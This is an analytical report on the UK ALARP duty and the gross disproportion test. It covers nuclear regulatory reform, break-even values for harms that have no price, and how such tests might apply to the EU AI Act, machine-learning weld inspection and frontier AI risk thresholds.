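A rising standard can be justified. If a filter becomes cheap, the law should require it in places where it was once too expensive, even though the hazard is the same. The ratchet is harmful when nobody compares the cost of the new protection with its benefit, which Fingleton found happens often. Companies routinely calculate how much a measure would reduce the risk, but seldom compare that reduction with the measure's cost.

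ONR's guidance includes several provisions to stop safety requirements from ratcheting upward. Like HSE, ONR tells its inspectors not to hold companies to best practice. A company that builds the same reactor several times can use the previous plant as a template, generally without reopening the old ALARP arguments, if the overall risk is low and the company takes account of what it has learned since.

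In evidence to the Taskforce, ONR (2025) also pointed out that the system had kept the public safe from nuclear hazards for over half a century. Inspectors can apply the system's broad goals to a new type of reactor without waiting for new rules, and some companies had given this as a reason for coming to Britain. In ONR's 2024 survey of 150 stakeholders, 72 per cent agreed that ONR acts proportionately. The survey is weak evidence about reactor design, because it asked about ONR's conduct in general, and a company can find its inspectors reasonable and still pay for unnecessary equipment.

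ONR conceded part of the criticism, acknowledging that in some cases regulators or companies had interpreted the duty in a way that led to disproportionate results. At Sellafield, the nuclear waste site in Cumbria, ONR had itself become too bureaucratic and at times too cautious, and the excessive caution left people exposed to an old hazard while engineers perfected the remedy. Senior people from the main organisations involved eventually met to ask what was delaying the clean-up. They chose simpler solutions that brought some of the work forward by decades, making the site safer sooner and at lower cost.

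ONR's *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025) acknowledged that companies do not often challenge its decisions, although it has procedures for them to do so. An independent review of ONR's culture had also found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion. Requirements ratchet up only if companies give way, and resisting can save them a lot. Fingleton reports that the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months by pressing for proportionate earthquake protection at one new building.

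### Is 0.02 mSv too low?

The dose objective for the public, 0.02 mSv a year, is derived from the yearly risk of death that HSE treats as broadly acceptable, which is one in a million. Under the linear model, a dose of 1,000 mSv carries a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer, so a dose of 0.02 mSv carries a risk of one in a million.

| Source or limit | Dose |
|---|---|
| ONR's objective for the public | 0.02 mSv a year |
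| One transatlantic flight | 0.08 mSv |
| Recommended maximum for planning a single new source | 0.3 mSv a year |
| Legal limit for the public | 1 mSv a year |
| Average from all sources in the UK | 2.7 mSv a year |
| Average in Cornwall, which has more natural radon gas | 8.3 mSv a year |

Fingleton calls the objective overly conservative because the average person already receives more than a hundred times as much radiation. The government agrees, and believes the objective leads regulators to impose upgrades that have no health benefit.

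The comparison with natural radiation has limits. People did not choose the radon in Cornwall, but no company profits from it either, whereas HSE's one-in-a-million figure is meant for risks that an employer imposes on others. The linear model also implies that the average dose of 2.7 mSv carries a risk of about one in 7,400 a year, which HSE would call unacceptable if it came from a factory. Either the model exaggerates the danger of small doses, as some critics believe, or people tolerate far more risk from nature than from industry. International radiation experts acknowledge that the model is uncertain at low doses but still consider it the best available basis for policy.

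Defenders of the objective say that it isn't binding. It only tells inspectors when to stop pressing for further safety improvements, and a company may stop earlier if going further would not be reasonably practicable. Fingleton replies that ONR describes the objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", so companies and inspectors treat them as targets. The defenders are right about the law, but a designer who wants quick approval will still aim to meet the objective, because inspectors stop pressing at that point.

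Raising the figure will be harder than the government's criticism of it implies. Ministers have ruled out changing the linear model, the legal dose limits or HSE's boundaries between the tolerability regions. If HSE's one-in-a-million boundary and the linear model's risk of 5 per cent per sievert both stay, the calculation still gives 0.02 mSv. An objective of 0.3 mSv would correspond to a risk of about one in 67,000, or 15 times what HSE calls broadly acceptable. To raise the figure, regulators would have to stop deriving dose targets from HSE's boundaries, and the government did ask an expert panel to consider whether that method is appropriate.

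At present the ALARP duty applies to risks of every size, including those below the objective. Fingleton also recommended that ministers direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as already ALARP unless there are "strong and compelling reasons" not to. A nuclear operator could then usually leave out even the £50 bracket for a loose fitting, and would no longer have to look for similarly cheap measures.

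### Recommendation 8 and the government's answer

The review's eighth recommendation was to replace the gross disproportion test through secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an existing Act. The question would become whether a measure is proportionate to the risk, judged by six factors:

1. the nature of the hazard
2. how likely it is to occur
3. how severe the harm could be and how many people it could foreseeably affect
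4. the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
5. any relevant policy guidance from the minister or regulator
6. whether the measure might prevent or restrict a desirable activity

Duty holders already weigh the first four. The fifth would let ministers influence the result without changing the law again. The sixth is the largest change, because the ALARP comparison does not normally count the benefits of the activity that creates the risk. Hitachi-GE could have used the sixth to argue that a 230-metre ramp might prevent anyone from building the reactor.

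The recommendation does not mention a disproportion factor, but this does not imply a factor of 1, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The six factors have no weights, and the test must take account of the level of risk, so an inspector could still expect a company to spend £3 million to remove £1 million of harm if the risk to the people exposed was close to the unacceptable region.

The government accepted all the review's recommendations in principle, but its response describes this one in two ways. In the main text, the government notes that no statute defines "grossly disproportionate" and promises to define it for employers in the nuclear industry, which would keep the test and clarify its meaning. In the annex's implementation plan, it instead promises to clarify the legal definition of "proportionality", with regard to the changes the review suggested, which could mean replacing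 the test.

The main text also reverses the test, describing employers as having to act unless the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost. Read literally, this would excuse an employer only when a measure's benefit far exceeded its cost. This is surely a slip, but the drafters of a legal definition will need to avoid it.

Two conditions limit what the new law can do. First, the government says the law must not reduce the protection of workers and the public. Any definition that let a company refuse a measure it must now adopt would reduce someone's protection, at least slightly. The law could still help by stopping demands that go beyond the present duty, as some did in Hitachi-GE's case.

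Second, the promise in the main text covers only the nuclear industry, while the Act covers every employer. If "reasonably practicable" meant different things at a nuclear site and the chemical works next door, their neighbours could have different protection from equal risks. Fingleton also wanted HSE to revise its general guidance, which would have spread the change to other industries.

### Where the reform stands in December 2026

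Gross disproportion is still the test. The government originally planned to finish changing it by the end of 2026, but several steps the change depends on are late or incomplete.

| Step | Date promised in March 2026 | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel defines tolerable risk for the nuclear industry | June 2026 | More than 90 days late at the end of September |
| Consultation on the legal definition | Summer 2026 | Unclear whether it has opened |
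| ONR publishes revised safety principles | December 2026 | Consultation on a draft closed on 18 September |
| New Nuclear Commission settles disputes between regulators | Summer 2028 | Legislation not yet in force in early September |
| All reforms | End of 2027 | Still the government's aim in November |

The Centre for British Progress, which tracked the government's promises, reported the delay. It found that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant headway, according to Wangmo (2026), *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, an article in the trade magazine Utility Week. The overdue items included the definitions of risk. ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026) reported in July that a separate panel overseeing the whole programme had met, but that panel is not responsible for defining tolerable risk.

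ONR and the Environment Agency sent ministers their own plans in September. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) describes simpler guidance on safety cases and a forum for chief executives, but does not mention the expert panel or the definition of gross disproportion. ONR's article *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), published by Innovation News Network, explains that ONR is acting as lead regulator until Parliament creates the commission. In November, Bradstock's OilPrice article *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (2026) still gave the end of 2027 as the overhaul's completion date.

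ONR has moved faster on its own documents. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the consultation on its Safety Assessment Principles, which contain the dose targets, opened on 27 July. In the draft, ONR (2026) replaces "numerical targets" with "risk indicators" and "basic safety objectives" with "regulatory focus levels". The new names address Fingleton's complaint, since a focus level is harder to mistake for something that a designer has to achieve, but they do not change the dose at which inspectors stop asking questions. The panel was supposed to inform these principles, and if it was still overdue at the end of September, people had to comment on the draft without its conclusions.

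A new ONR policy, also covered in Wangmo's article, restates that the law does not prescribe relevant good practice. In the meantime, the UK government is relying on its *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* (BAT, or "best available techniques", is a similar duty in environmental law). One principle is that companies should be able to get a second opinion when they disagree with a regulator. This could do more to counter the ratchet than a new definition would, as long as companies believe that seeking a second opinion will not delay their projects.

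The United States is going further. An executive order signalled a move away from the linear model and from the country's similar rule, "as low as reasonably achievable". A proposal to drop the rule followed in July 2026.

### Is there still a reason for "gross"?

Fingleton objects to the word because the courts have used it inconsistently, as Lord Mance's remark shows, because other countries do without it, and because it is hard to reconcile with greater use of cost-benefit analysis. The last objection is the most serious. The value of preventing a fatality already reflects what people would pay for safety. In HSE's example, each person would pay £10 to cut their risk of death by one in 100,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the law can require a company to spend up to £100 per person on that reduction. If the company recovers the £100 through electricity bills, and the customers who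 pay those bills are the people protected, they pay £100 for safety worth £10 to them and would be £90 better off without the measure.

But the millions of customers who share the cost of a reactor's safety systems are mostly not the people at risk, who live in a few nearby towns. People usually ask for more money to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an existing one. An analyst who valued the residents' risk by the compensation they would accept would therefore get a higher figure for the benefit of a safety measure, which would account for some of the extra spending that the gross disproportion test requires. This reasoning supports a high disproportion factor for members of the public who face a high risk. The support is weaker for workers, whose wages may already compensate them for some of the danger.

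The usual defence of "gross" is that estimates of risk can be badly wrong. Error by itself justifies a factor above 1 only if overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out. They don't when, for example, an estimate is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. Suppose a serious accident is equally likely to have a yearly frequency of one in 10,000, one in 100,000 or one in a million. The average of the three is 3.7 times the middle figure, so an analyst who uses the middle figure will understate the expected benefit of preventing the accident. A factor of about 4 would correct this.

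This defence does not apply if the analyst has already used the average or a deliberately pessimistic figure. It also does not fit how the nuclear industry sets the factor. According to Fingleton, the factor depends on how close the plant is to the unacceptable level, so a well-understood risk near that level gets a factor of 10, while a guess about a risk near the objective gets a factor of 1. If "gross" were mainly a protection against error, the guess should get the larger factor.

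A better argument for the factor is that the duty holder estimates both the cost and the benefit, and saves money if the cost looks high and the benefit low. ONR warns its inspectors to check that companies have not inflated their costs. A company that overstates the cost by half and reports only half the benefit makes the ratio of cost to benefit look three times as high as it is. With a factor of 1, it could refuse a measure whose benefits were worth nearly three times its cost. With a factor of 3, it could refuse only measures that really cost more than their benefits were worth. Independent checking would correct the exaggeration more precisely, but it takes time, and an inspector cannot re-estimate every figure in a safety case.

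Defenders of gross disproportion also say that the priced benefits of a safety measure leave out some of the harms it would prevent. This is plausible for a nuclear accident, since fear and the loss of a home town can outlast any radiation injury. A company that included all such harms at full value, used average frequencies and had its figures checked would remove most of the case for a factor above 1. Few companies do all that. Gross disproportion protects people when the estimates are poor, though ordinary proportionality works well when they are good.

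If the government defined "grossly disproportionate" as a single number, the definition would ignore differences in how uncertain companies' estimates are. A fixed factor of 10 would make companies pay for uncertainty they had already removed, while a factor of 2 would reward companies that had hardly investigated their risks. Letting the factor fall as the evidence improved would give companies a financial reason to produce better estimates. It would also help them make their case to a sceptical inspector, and Hitachi-GE needed that help more than it needed a change in the law.

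## What the cases do with harms that have no price

Public alarm, dead fish and the loss of a home town have no accepted money value, but someone still has to decide how much to spend on preventing them. Courts, regulators and companies have used five methods, often more than one at a time.

| Method | Example | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow good practice instead of weighing | The lift limit in the fuel pool dispute | An established control for a similar hazard | New hazards, and old rules that do not fit |
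| Calculate a cost per physical unit | Pounds per fish at Hinkley Point C | One kind of harm and a benchmark | Mixed harms |
| Limit how often each severity of harm may happen | Chemical spills into rivers | Agreed severity bands and accident frequencies | Choosing further measures in the tolerable region |
| Build a margin into k | HSE's factor of 10 for an explosion | Unpriced harm that rises and falls with priced harm | Harm that is mostly or wholly unpriced |
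| Give reasons, with the burden of proof on the duty holder | The mine roof in *Edwards* | Someone independent who can judge the reasons | Companies that give way rather than argue |

A duty holder who follows good practice does not have to weigh risk against cost, because whoever set the practice is supposed to have done so already. That earlier judgement does not always fit the case at hand. *ALARP Evaluation* (Bowles, 2003), a paper on dam safety, describes a remote dam whose spillway can already handle 95 per cent of the largest flood engineers plan for. Enlarging the spillway might count as good practice, but the cost would probably fail the ALARP test. *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation* (Radov, Spackman and Koenig, 2016), a study that ONR commissioned, found no analysis of borderline cases in which a standard only appears to be relevant.

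A cost per physical unit works best when there is only one kind of harm, such as radiation dose. Training slides from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2021) include an exercise about scaffolders whose combined dose on a job will be 20 millisieverts (mSv). Option A would lower the total to 18 mSv for €500, and option B would lower it to 16 mSv for €4,000. A costs €250 per mSv avoided and B €1,000. These ratios show that A is better value, but not whether B is worth buying as well.

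To decide whether a dose reduction is worth its cost, EDF's French operation uses a reference value of €650 per mSv for workers who receive up to 10 mSv a year and €1,300 for those who receive 10 to 16. Option B is therefore too expensive for scaffolders who average 8 mSv a year but worthwhile for those who average 12. The reference value is a price, so the method only postpones pricing until someone has to make a decision. The American nuclear regulator also prices radiation dose, while Britain considered doing so and decided against it. Radov and colleagues suggest that ONR could still calculate the cost per mSv of individual measures to see whether it asks for more in some places than in others.

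Frequency limits can be applied to an intolerable risk without pricing the harm, but a single severity band can cover harms of very different sizes. A measure that shortened the polluted stretch of a river from 180 km to 20 km would leave the severity rating at 3, while one that shortened it from 11 km to 9 km would lower the rating to 2. If the river took three years to recover, the second measure would make the maximum tolerable frequency ten times higher, although it would spare only 2 km of river.

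Reasoned judgement can cover any kind of harm, but it depends on companies being willing to defend their refusal to adopt a safety measure. Radov and colleagues found only one case in which a company had opposed the clear wishes of ONR's inspectors. EDF disputed the need for a vent in the containment building of its new reactor design. The dispute was expensive, but it cost EDF less than the vent would have.

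On the railways, ministers made the judgement about public concern, and no duty holder had to prove anything. According to Radov and colleagues, HSE never considered gross disproportion when it compared the two train protection systems.

### The break-even value

The break-even values for public concern about train crashes and for damage to a river both come from the same inequality. Let U be the value of the unpriced harm that a measure would avert. If the disproportion factor applies to all the harm, the duty holder may refuse the measure only if

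C > k × (B + U)

Dividing both sides by k and then subtracting B gives

U < C/k − B

Suppose a measure costs £30 million, its priced benefit is £2 million and k is 3. Dividing £30 million by 3 gives £10 million, and subtracting the £2 million leaves £8 million. The duty holder may refuse the measure only if the unpriced harm it would avert is worth less than £8 million.

The break-even value depends heavily on k. It is £28 million when k is 1 and only £1 million when k is 10. If k is 15 or more, the measure is compulsory even if the unpriced harm is given no value. Errors in B matter less in this example. If the true priced benefit were three times as large, the break-even value would fall from £8 million to £4 million.

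The £8 million is an expected value, so it already accounts for how likely the accident is. If the measure lowers the chance of an accident by one in 1,000 over its life, the unpriced harm would have to be worth £8 billion if the accident happened. In a town of 100,000 people, that is £80,000 per person for fear, disruption and the loss of the area around their homes. If the measure lowers the chance by one in ten, the figure is £800 per person.

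Whether k should multiply U depends on why k is above 1. If k allows for errors in the estimated likelihood of the accident, which affect priced and unpriced harm equally, it should multiply both. If k is above 1 only to allow for unpriced harm, it should fall to 1 once U is in the calculation, and the break-even value of U becomes £28 million. If k gives extra weight to deaths and injuries alone, it should multiply only B, and the duty holder may refuse the measure if U is below £24 million.

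People do not have to agree on U if all their estimates fall on the same side of the break-even value. The Environment Agency used a similar idea when it had nine months to assess more than 900 schemes for improving water quality, as Hope and Palmer (2001), in *Assessing water quality improvement schemes*, describe. Local staff scored each scheme on nine benefits, including angling, drinking water and nature conservation. Members of focus groups then gave their own weights to each benefit and to cost, and nobody tried to make them agree. The Agency sorted the schemes into three lists:

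- schemes that were worthwhile under everyone's weights
- schemes that were worthwhile under some people's weights but not others'
- schemes that were not worthwhile under anyone's weights

Only the middle list needed further argument about values. The same sorting works for the £30 million measure. If ecologists' estimates of U range from £1 million to £5 million, the duty holder may refuse the measure. If they range from £10 million to £50 million, the duty holder must adopt it. If they range from £3 million to £20 million, the duty holder has not shown gross disproportion and will struggle to justify refusing.

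Scoring can also mislead. To rank the schemes within each list, the Agency divided their benefits by a score for cost instead of the cost itself. A £30 million scheme scored 100 for cost and a £500,000 scheme scored 50, so the ranking treated the first as twice as expensive when it was 60 times as expensive. Scoring is still an established alternative to cost-benefit analysis (CBA). *A comparison of CBA and MAUT for ALARP decision-making* (French, Atherton and Bedford, 1999) compares CBA with multi-attribute utility theory (MAUT), a formal version of scoring.

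The break-even value also treats a one-in-1,000 chance of losing £8 billion as equivalent to losing £8 million for certain. Many people would pay more to avoid the first. Aven (2017), in *On some foundational issues related to cost-benefit and risk*, notes wide agreement that decisions about extreme consequences should look beyond expected values, though the argument for this isn't straightforward. Abrahamsen, Selvik and Abrahamsen (2017), in *A note on the layered approach for implementing ALARP*, discuss a procedure that allows for such concerns. The analyst does a crude analysis, then a more detailed one, and finally considers other issues, including uncertainty. A break-even value would be useful before the final step because it shows how much those other issues would have to matter.

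### Why a larger factor is a poor substitute

Regulators have often left the unpriced harms, U, out of the calculation and relied on the disproportion factor, k, to cover them. Radov and colleagues report that ONR's factors of 2 to 10 may reflect effects missing from the priced analysis, such as what a major accident would do to future energy policy. In 2006 the government explained gross disproportion largely by differences in how people value protection from different kinds of risk.

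Substituting k × B for B + U gives the right answer only if the unpriced harm, U, equals (k − 1) times the priced harm, B. A factor of 10 therefore assumes that the unpriced harm is always worth nine times the priced harm. This might be roughly right for similar accidents, such as train crashes, if public alarm grows with the number of deaths, but it can be badly wrong when the mix of harms varies.

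Counting only priced benefits fails most clearly when a measure has none, such as one that only protects wildlife nobody could restore. With k at 10, the most the company would have to spend is ten times zero, so it could refuse to spend even £1. If it used the break-even value instead, it could refuse to spend £100,000 only if protecting the wildlife was worth less than £10,000.

A larger factor also leaves measures in the same order. Suppose a chemical company is considering two measures that cost £2 million each, a blast wall to protect its workers and a catchment basin to protect a river. Imagine we somehow know the value of the unpriced harm.

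| | Blast wall | Catchment basin |
|---|---|---|
| Priced benefit | £1 million | £0.5 million |
| Spending limit when k is 3 | £3 million | £1.5 million |
| Result | Required | May refuse |
| Unpriced benefit | £0.1 million | £2 million |
| Total benefit | £1.1 million | £2.5 million |

With a factor of k = 3, the company must build the wall and may refuse the basin, although the basin would avert more than twice as much harm. In an ordinary cost-benefit test that included the unpriced harm, the basin would pass and the wall would fail. Raising k to 10 would make both compulsory, but the wall would still look like the better investment. HSE varies k with the level of risk and the severity of an accident, which can change how measures at different sites rank, but it does not raise k just because more of the harm is unpriced.

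The third fault is counting unpriced harm twice, once through k and again separately. Suppose a company is considering a measure that costs £12 million, with a priced benefit of £2 million and an unpriced benefit of £4 million. A factor of 3 on the priced benefit gives a limit of £6 million, which already covers both. If the company also adds the £4 million to B and keeps the factor of 3, the limit rises to £18 million. It would then have to spend £12 million to avert £6 million of harm, even though the factor was only meant to cover the harm now included in B.

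UKOPA's guidance (2025) avoids double counting societal concern by distinguishing it from "societal risk", the risk of an accident that harms many people. The public inquiry and loss of confidence after Ladbroke Grove are examples of societal concern. Only societal risk counts in the comparison for a particular ALARP decision. This keeps the calculation simple but gives societal concern no weight. Societal concern would also be hard to measure. The UK government's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* calls it a "somewhat elusive and nebulous" concept.

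Radov and colleagues would list the important unpriced effects next to the priced ones and judge whether the cost is proportionate to all of them. They warn that a multiplier "risks appearing arbitrary". Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, set out to resolve the conflict between gross disproportion and cost-benefit analysis. Radov and colleagues' approach could remove some of that conflict, because a measure that fails a test of its priced benefits can pass once the unpriced ones are included.

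A larger factor still gives some protection against harms that nobody thought to list, and it is harder for a company to argue away than a list is. For a quick analysis of an accident that would mainly kill and injure people, a larger k is better than treating everything unpriced as worthless. But when the main harm is to a river, the duty holder needs to consider U directly.

### Does refusing a measure put a price on the harm?

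The gross disproportion test is attractive partly because it seems not to require a price for every harm. The judges in *Edwards* decided the case without putting a price on a miner's life. In *ALARP and CBA all in the same game*, Ale, Hartford and Slater (2015) observed that ALARP and cost-benefit analysis seem to be opposite extremes of decision-making, with ALARP at the qualitative end.

But every refusal implies an upper limit on U, the value placed on the unpriced harm. A company that refuses the £30 million measure, with a priced benefit of £2 million and a factor k of 3, can justify this only if U is less than £8 million. If the company has never chosen a value for k, the refusal still requires U to be less than £28 million, because k is at least 1.

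Requiring a measure implies a lower limit on U in the same way. Suppose a regulator lets the company refuse the £30 million measure but makes it adopt another that costs £21 million and has the same benefits. The second decision implies that U is at least £5 million (£21 million divided by 3, minus £2 million). Together, the decisions put U between £5 million and £8 million. After several more decisions, the limits might be close enough to use as a price.

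Ale, Hartford and Slater (2018), in *The practical value of a life*, object to inferring the value of a life from past decisions. They cite a survey of about 500 life-saving measures, in which the cost per life saved varied by orders of magnitude. This may be because making a road safer costs less than making a plant full of toxic chemicals safer, rather than because society values some lives far more than others. They argue that governments mostly spend money where people complain, without considering the value of a life, so it would be "a miracle" if their decisions implied consistent values.

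This is a good reason not to treat the limits as a record of what anyone believed. It does not defeat the argument that refusals imply limits, because that argument is about what would have to be true for a refusal to be justified. A government's decisions are inconsistent if it rejects one measure and adopts another that costs more per life saved. Differences in cost among the measures it adopts do not prove inconsistency. Adopting a road barrier at £1,000 per life saved implies only that a life is worth at least £1,000, so the government could consistently spend £1 million per life elsewhere.

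Ale and colleagues also describe an early American study by John Morrall, which found more consistency than this variation suggests. Morrall found that the government had adopted measures costing up to about $140 million per life saved and rejected those that cost more. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling later argued that many such estimates were wrong.

One measure may also prevent several unpriced harms, and the limit then applies to all of them together. For dams, Bowles subtracts the economic savings from the cost of a measure and divides the remainder by the expected number of lives saved. The results for about 400 dams ranged from zero to more than US$10 trillion per life. Bowles notes that an analyst could instead assign some of the cost to protecting the environment, the community or the owner's reputation. If the £30 million measure protects a river and also prevents public alarm,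 the £8 million limit applies to both harms combined, and refusing the measure does not show how much of that limit is for the harm to the river.

Defenders of the test can accept that refusing a measure implies an upper limit on the value of what it would protect, and reply that a limit is a much weaker commitment than a price. A company that treats protecting a river as worth less than £8 million has not said whether it is worth £7 million or £70,000, or claimed a right to ruin the river in return for £8 million. People who disagree about whether a shad is worth £5 or £500 may all agree that it is worth less than £5,000, and that agreement is enough to settle some decisions.

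The reply works well for a single decision but is weaker for a regulator that makes hundreds of similar decisions, because treating like cases alike will gradually narrow the limits. Some people reject even a limit because they believe a river and a sum of money cannot be compared. They can defend an absolute ban on harming the river, but if they accept that some cost of protecting it would be too high, they have accepted a limit, even if they cannot say exactly where it is.

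Deciding who should set the limit is harder. Ale and colleagues point out that people who live near a dangerous plant never offered their lives for sale, and they compare asking them what they would pay for safety to demanding a ransom. A similar problem arises when a company refuses a safety measure, because the company is deciding how much harm to other people it may leave in place.

The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends wider use of evidence-based values to make decisions more consistent and transparent. Ale and colleagues doubt that standard values can settle contentious cases and would leave those to political debate. A published break-even value would help with either approach, because it gives a company's neighbours a specific claim to dispute, such as that protecting their river is worth less than £8 million. A bare statement that a measure is "grossly disproportionate"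 is hard for them to dispute.

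## AI rules: proposals to adopt the test

The European Union had to choose between ALARP and a stricter duty when it wrote the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sifts job applications, scores borrowers or helps run a power grid. These providers must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and EU lawmakers disagreed about how far they should have to reduce them.

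### From "possible" to "technically feasible"

In 2021 the European Commission proposed that AI providers reduce risks "as far as possible". The phrase came from EU medical device law, which lets manufacturers stop when reducing risk further would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission left that qualification out. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how strictly the Commission had read the phrase before. In 2010 the Commission objected to a medical device standard that treated "as far as possible" like ALARP. Under the standard's European version, manufacturers then had to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations".

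In 2023 the European Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible" instead, and wanted the remaining risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to cover only risks that a provider could reasonably mitigate. The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, uses parts of both proposals. Providers must reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and the remaining risk must be "acceptable". But the Article covers only risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through design or technical information.

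Suppose engineers could build a further protection, but it would cost 50 times its priced benefit.

| Rule | Must the provider adopt it? |
|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Yes, if cost does not count |
| Parliament, 2023 | Probably not, if "reasonably" lets the provider consider cost |
| Final Article 9 | Unclear |
| ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10 | No, unless the unpriced harm is large enough |

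The final text is unclear because "technically feasible" suggests yes and "reasonably mitigated" suggests no. Read literally, the text also leaves a grave risk outside the Article if no reasonable design change could reduce it. Under HSE's tolerability framework, such a risk would be a reason to stop the activity.

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the final version of the Article as requiring manufacturers to keep reducing risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. The Article does not mention gross disproportion, and Teichmann's footnote for the claim cites a paper on investment risk. A court might adopt this interpretation, but a provider cannot yet rely on it.

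Courts will not have to decide soon, because an amending law has postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending law took effect six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance was harder than expected partly because technical standards were late.

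### Would ALARP have been better?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP as a "third way" between the Commission's wording and Parliament's. They object to "as far as possible" mainly because it gives no stopping point. A provider can always add one more measure. After the change to the medical device standard, the bodies that certify devices reported that nobody knew when to stop. Some consultants told manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document, so cost still influenced decisions but regulators could no longer see how.

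Under ALARP, a provider would count costs openly but give safety much more weight. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this suits AI, where some harms are unlikely but very grave, because the disproportion a provider must accept grows with the risk. They would also count any loss of usefulness, although the British comparison normally leaves out the activity's benefits. Their example is an electrosurgical tool that becomes safer but useless if its maker reduces the power too far.

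The first argument for the stricter wording is that, without it, a company would judge, before anyone had used its system, how much discrimination or loss of privacy other people should bear. It would save money whenever it resolved a doubt in its own favour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this a strong objection. It is also easier for an inspector to check whether a measure is feasible than whether the company's cost figures are honest. Finally, a strict rule makes clear to careless companies that cost will not excuse them.

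Fundamental rights make the objection stronger because they have no accepted price. A company that counted only priced harm could refuse to spend anything on making a recruitment tool fairer. A break-even value would reduce this problem. If a correction costs £300,000, protects 500 applicants from unfair rejection and has no priced benefit, a company using a factor of 3 could refuse it only by claiming that fair treatment was worth less than £200 to each applicant, which few companies would want to defend in public.

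ALARP therefore seems the better rule if someone independent checks how companies weigh costs against risks. British inspectors can demand a company's reasons, and a company taken to court has to prove its case. Under the AI Act, most providers certify their own systems. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that changing the wording would not be enough, and also ask for guidance from a public regulator and a say for the people affected. Without those, the Act's "technically feasible" wording at least makes it harder for a provider to use cost as an excuse.

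### A model that inspects welds

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, apply the test to machine learning in safety-critical engineering, where most harms have a price. Three of the five authors list HSE as an affiliation. They define model risk as the expected cost of acting on a model's outputs. When there are only a few possible outputs and situations, the formula is

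R = Σ Pr(s) × Pr(o | s) × I(s, o)

Here s is the true situation, such as a cracked weld, and o is what the model reports. Pr(s) is how common the situation is, and Pr(o | s) is how often the model gives that report in that situation. I(s, o) is the cost of acting on the report minus the benefits. R is the total over every combination of s and o, and the firm chooses the option with the lowest R.

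Their example is a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. The firm can use a human inspector, the model alone, or a hybrid in which the inspector checks only the welds where the model reports one of the two most serious defects. These are the expected costs per image for two of the four conditions they studied:

| Condition of weld | Inspector | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
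| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |

The inspector costs £350 per image and is assumed never to make a mistake. The model missed 2 of 64 cracks in testing. Allowing for the small sample raises its estimated miss rate to about 4.4 per cent. The assumed cost of a failure from a missed crack averages about £48,750, so missed cracks add about £2,150 to the expected cost of each cracked weld. If cracks are the only defect, the hybrid is cheaper than the inspector when more than 87.2 per cent of the welds are sound.

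Suppose 50 of a firm's 1,000 welds are cracked. The inspector would cost £400,000, including repairs. The hybrid would cost about £214,000, including £108,000 in expected failure costs from the roughly two cracks it would miss. On these figures, Di Francesco and colleagues would choose the hybrid.

The gross disproportion test can give a different answer from that of Di Francesco and colleagues, who stop adding checks once the cost of further checks exceeds the benefit. They call this ALARP, but it is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with k equal to 1. Excluding the cost of failures, the inspector costs about £294,000 more than the hybrid and removes £108,000 of expected harm, a ratio of 2.7. If all of that harm is to other people, a firm using a factor of 3 or 10 would have to keep the inspector.

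They use the same stopping point to decide how much to spend on testing the model. Further testing is worth paying for only if the results might change the firm's choice. For 100 images of welds with a defect called lack of penetration, even perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth no more than £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because the firm would make the same choice whatever it learned. This part of the method would be useful under any disproportion factor, because it directs testing to cases where the results could change the decision.

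The method needs a list of possible situations, a tested error rate for each and a cost for every mistake. A weld inspector can supply these, but the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) would find it harder, because customers use the model for thousands of different tasks and some of the harms people fear most have never happened.

### Thresholds for frontier models

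In 2024, frontier developers were starting to publish rules for when a model was too dangerous to release without further protection. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared two kinds of threshold for such rules. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a given harm, such as a rule that a model must not raise the chance of a biological attack by more than a stated amount.

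Risk thresholds address the harm directly, but companies could not estimate the risks reliably. They knew what their models could do, but they had few past incidents to learn from and did not know how many people wanted to misuse the models. Governments were better placed to know that. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

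They described ALARP as one way to use two risk thresholds together. The result resembles HSE's tolerability regions, except that the British duty also applies below the lower threshold.

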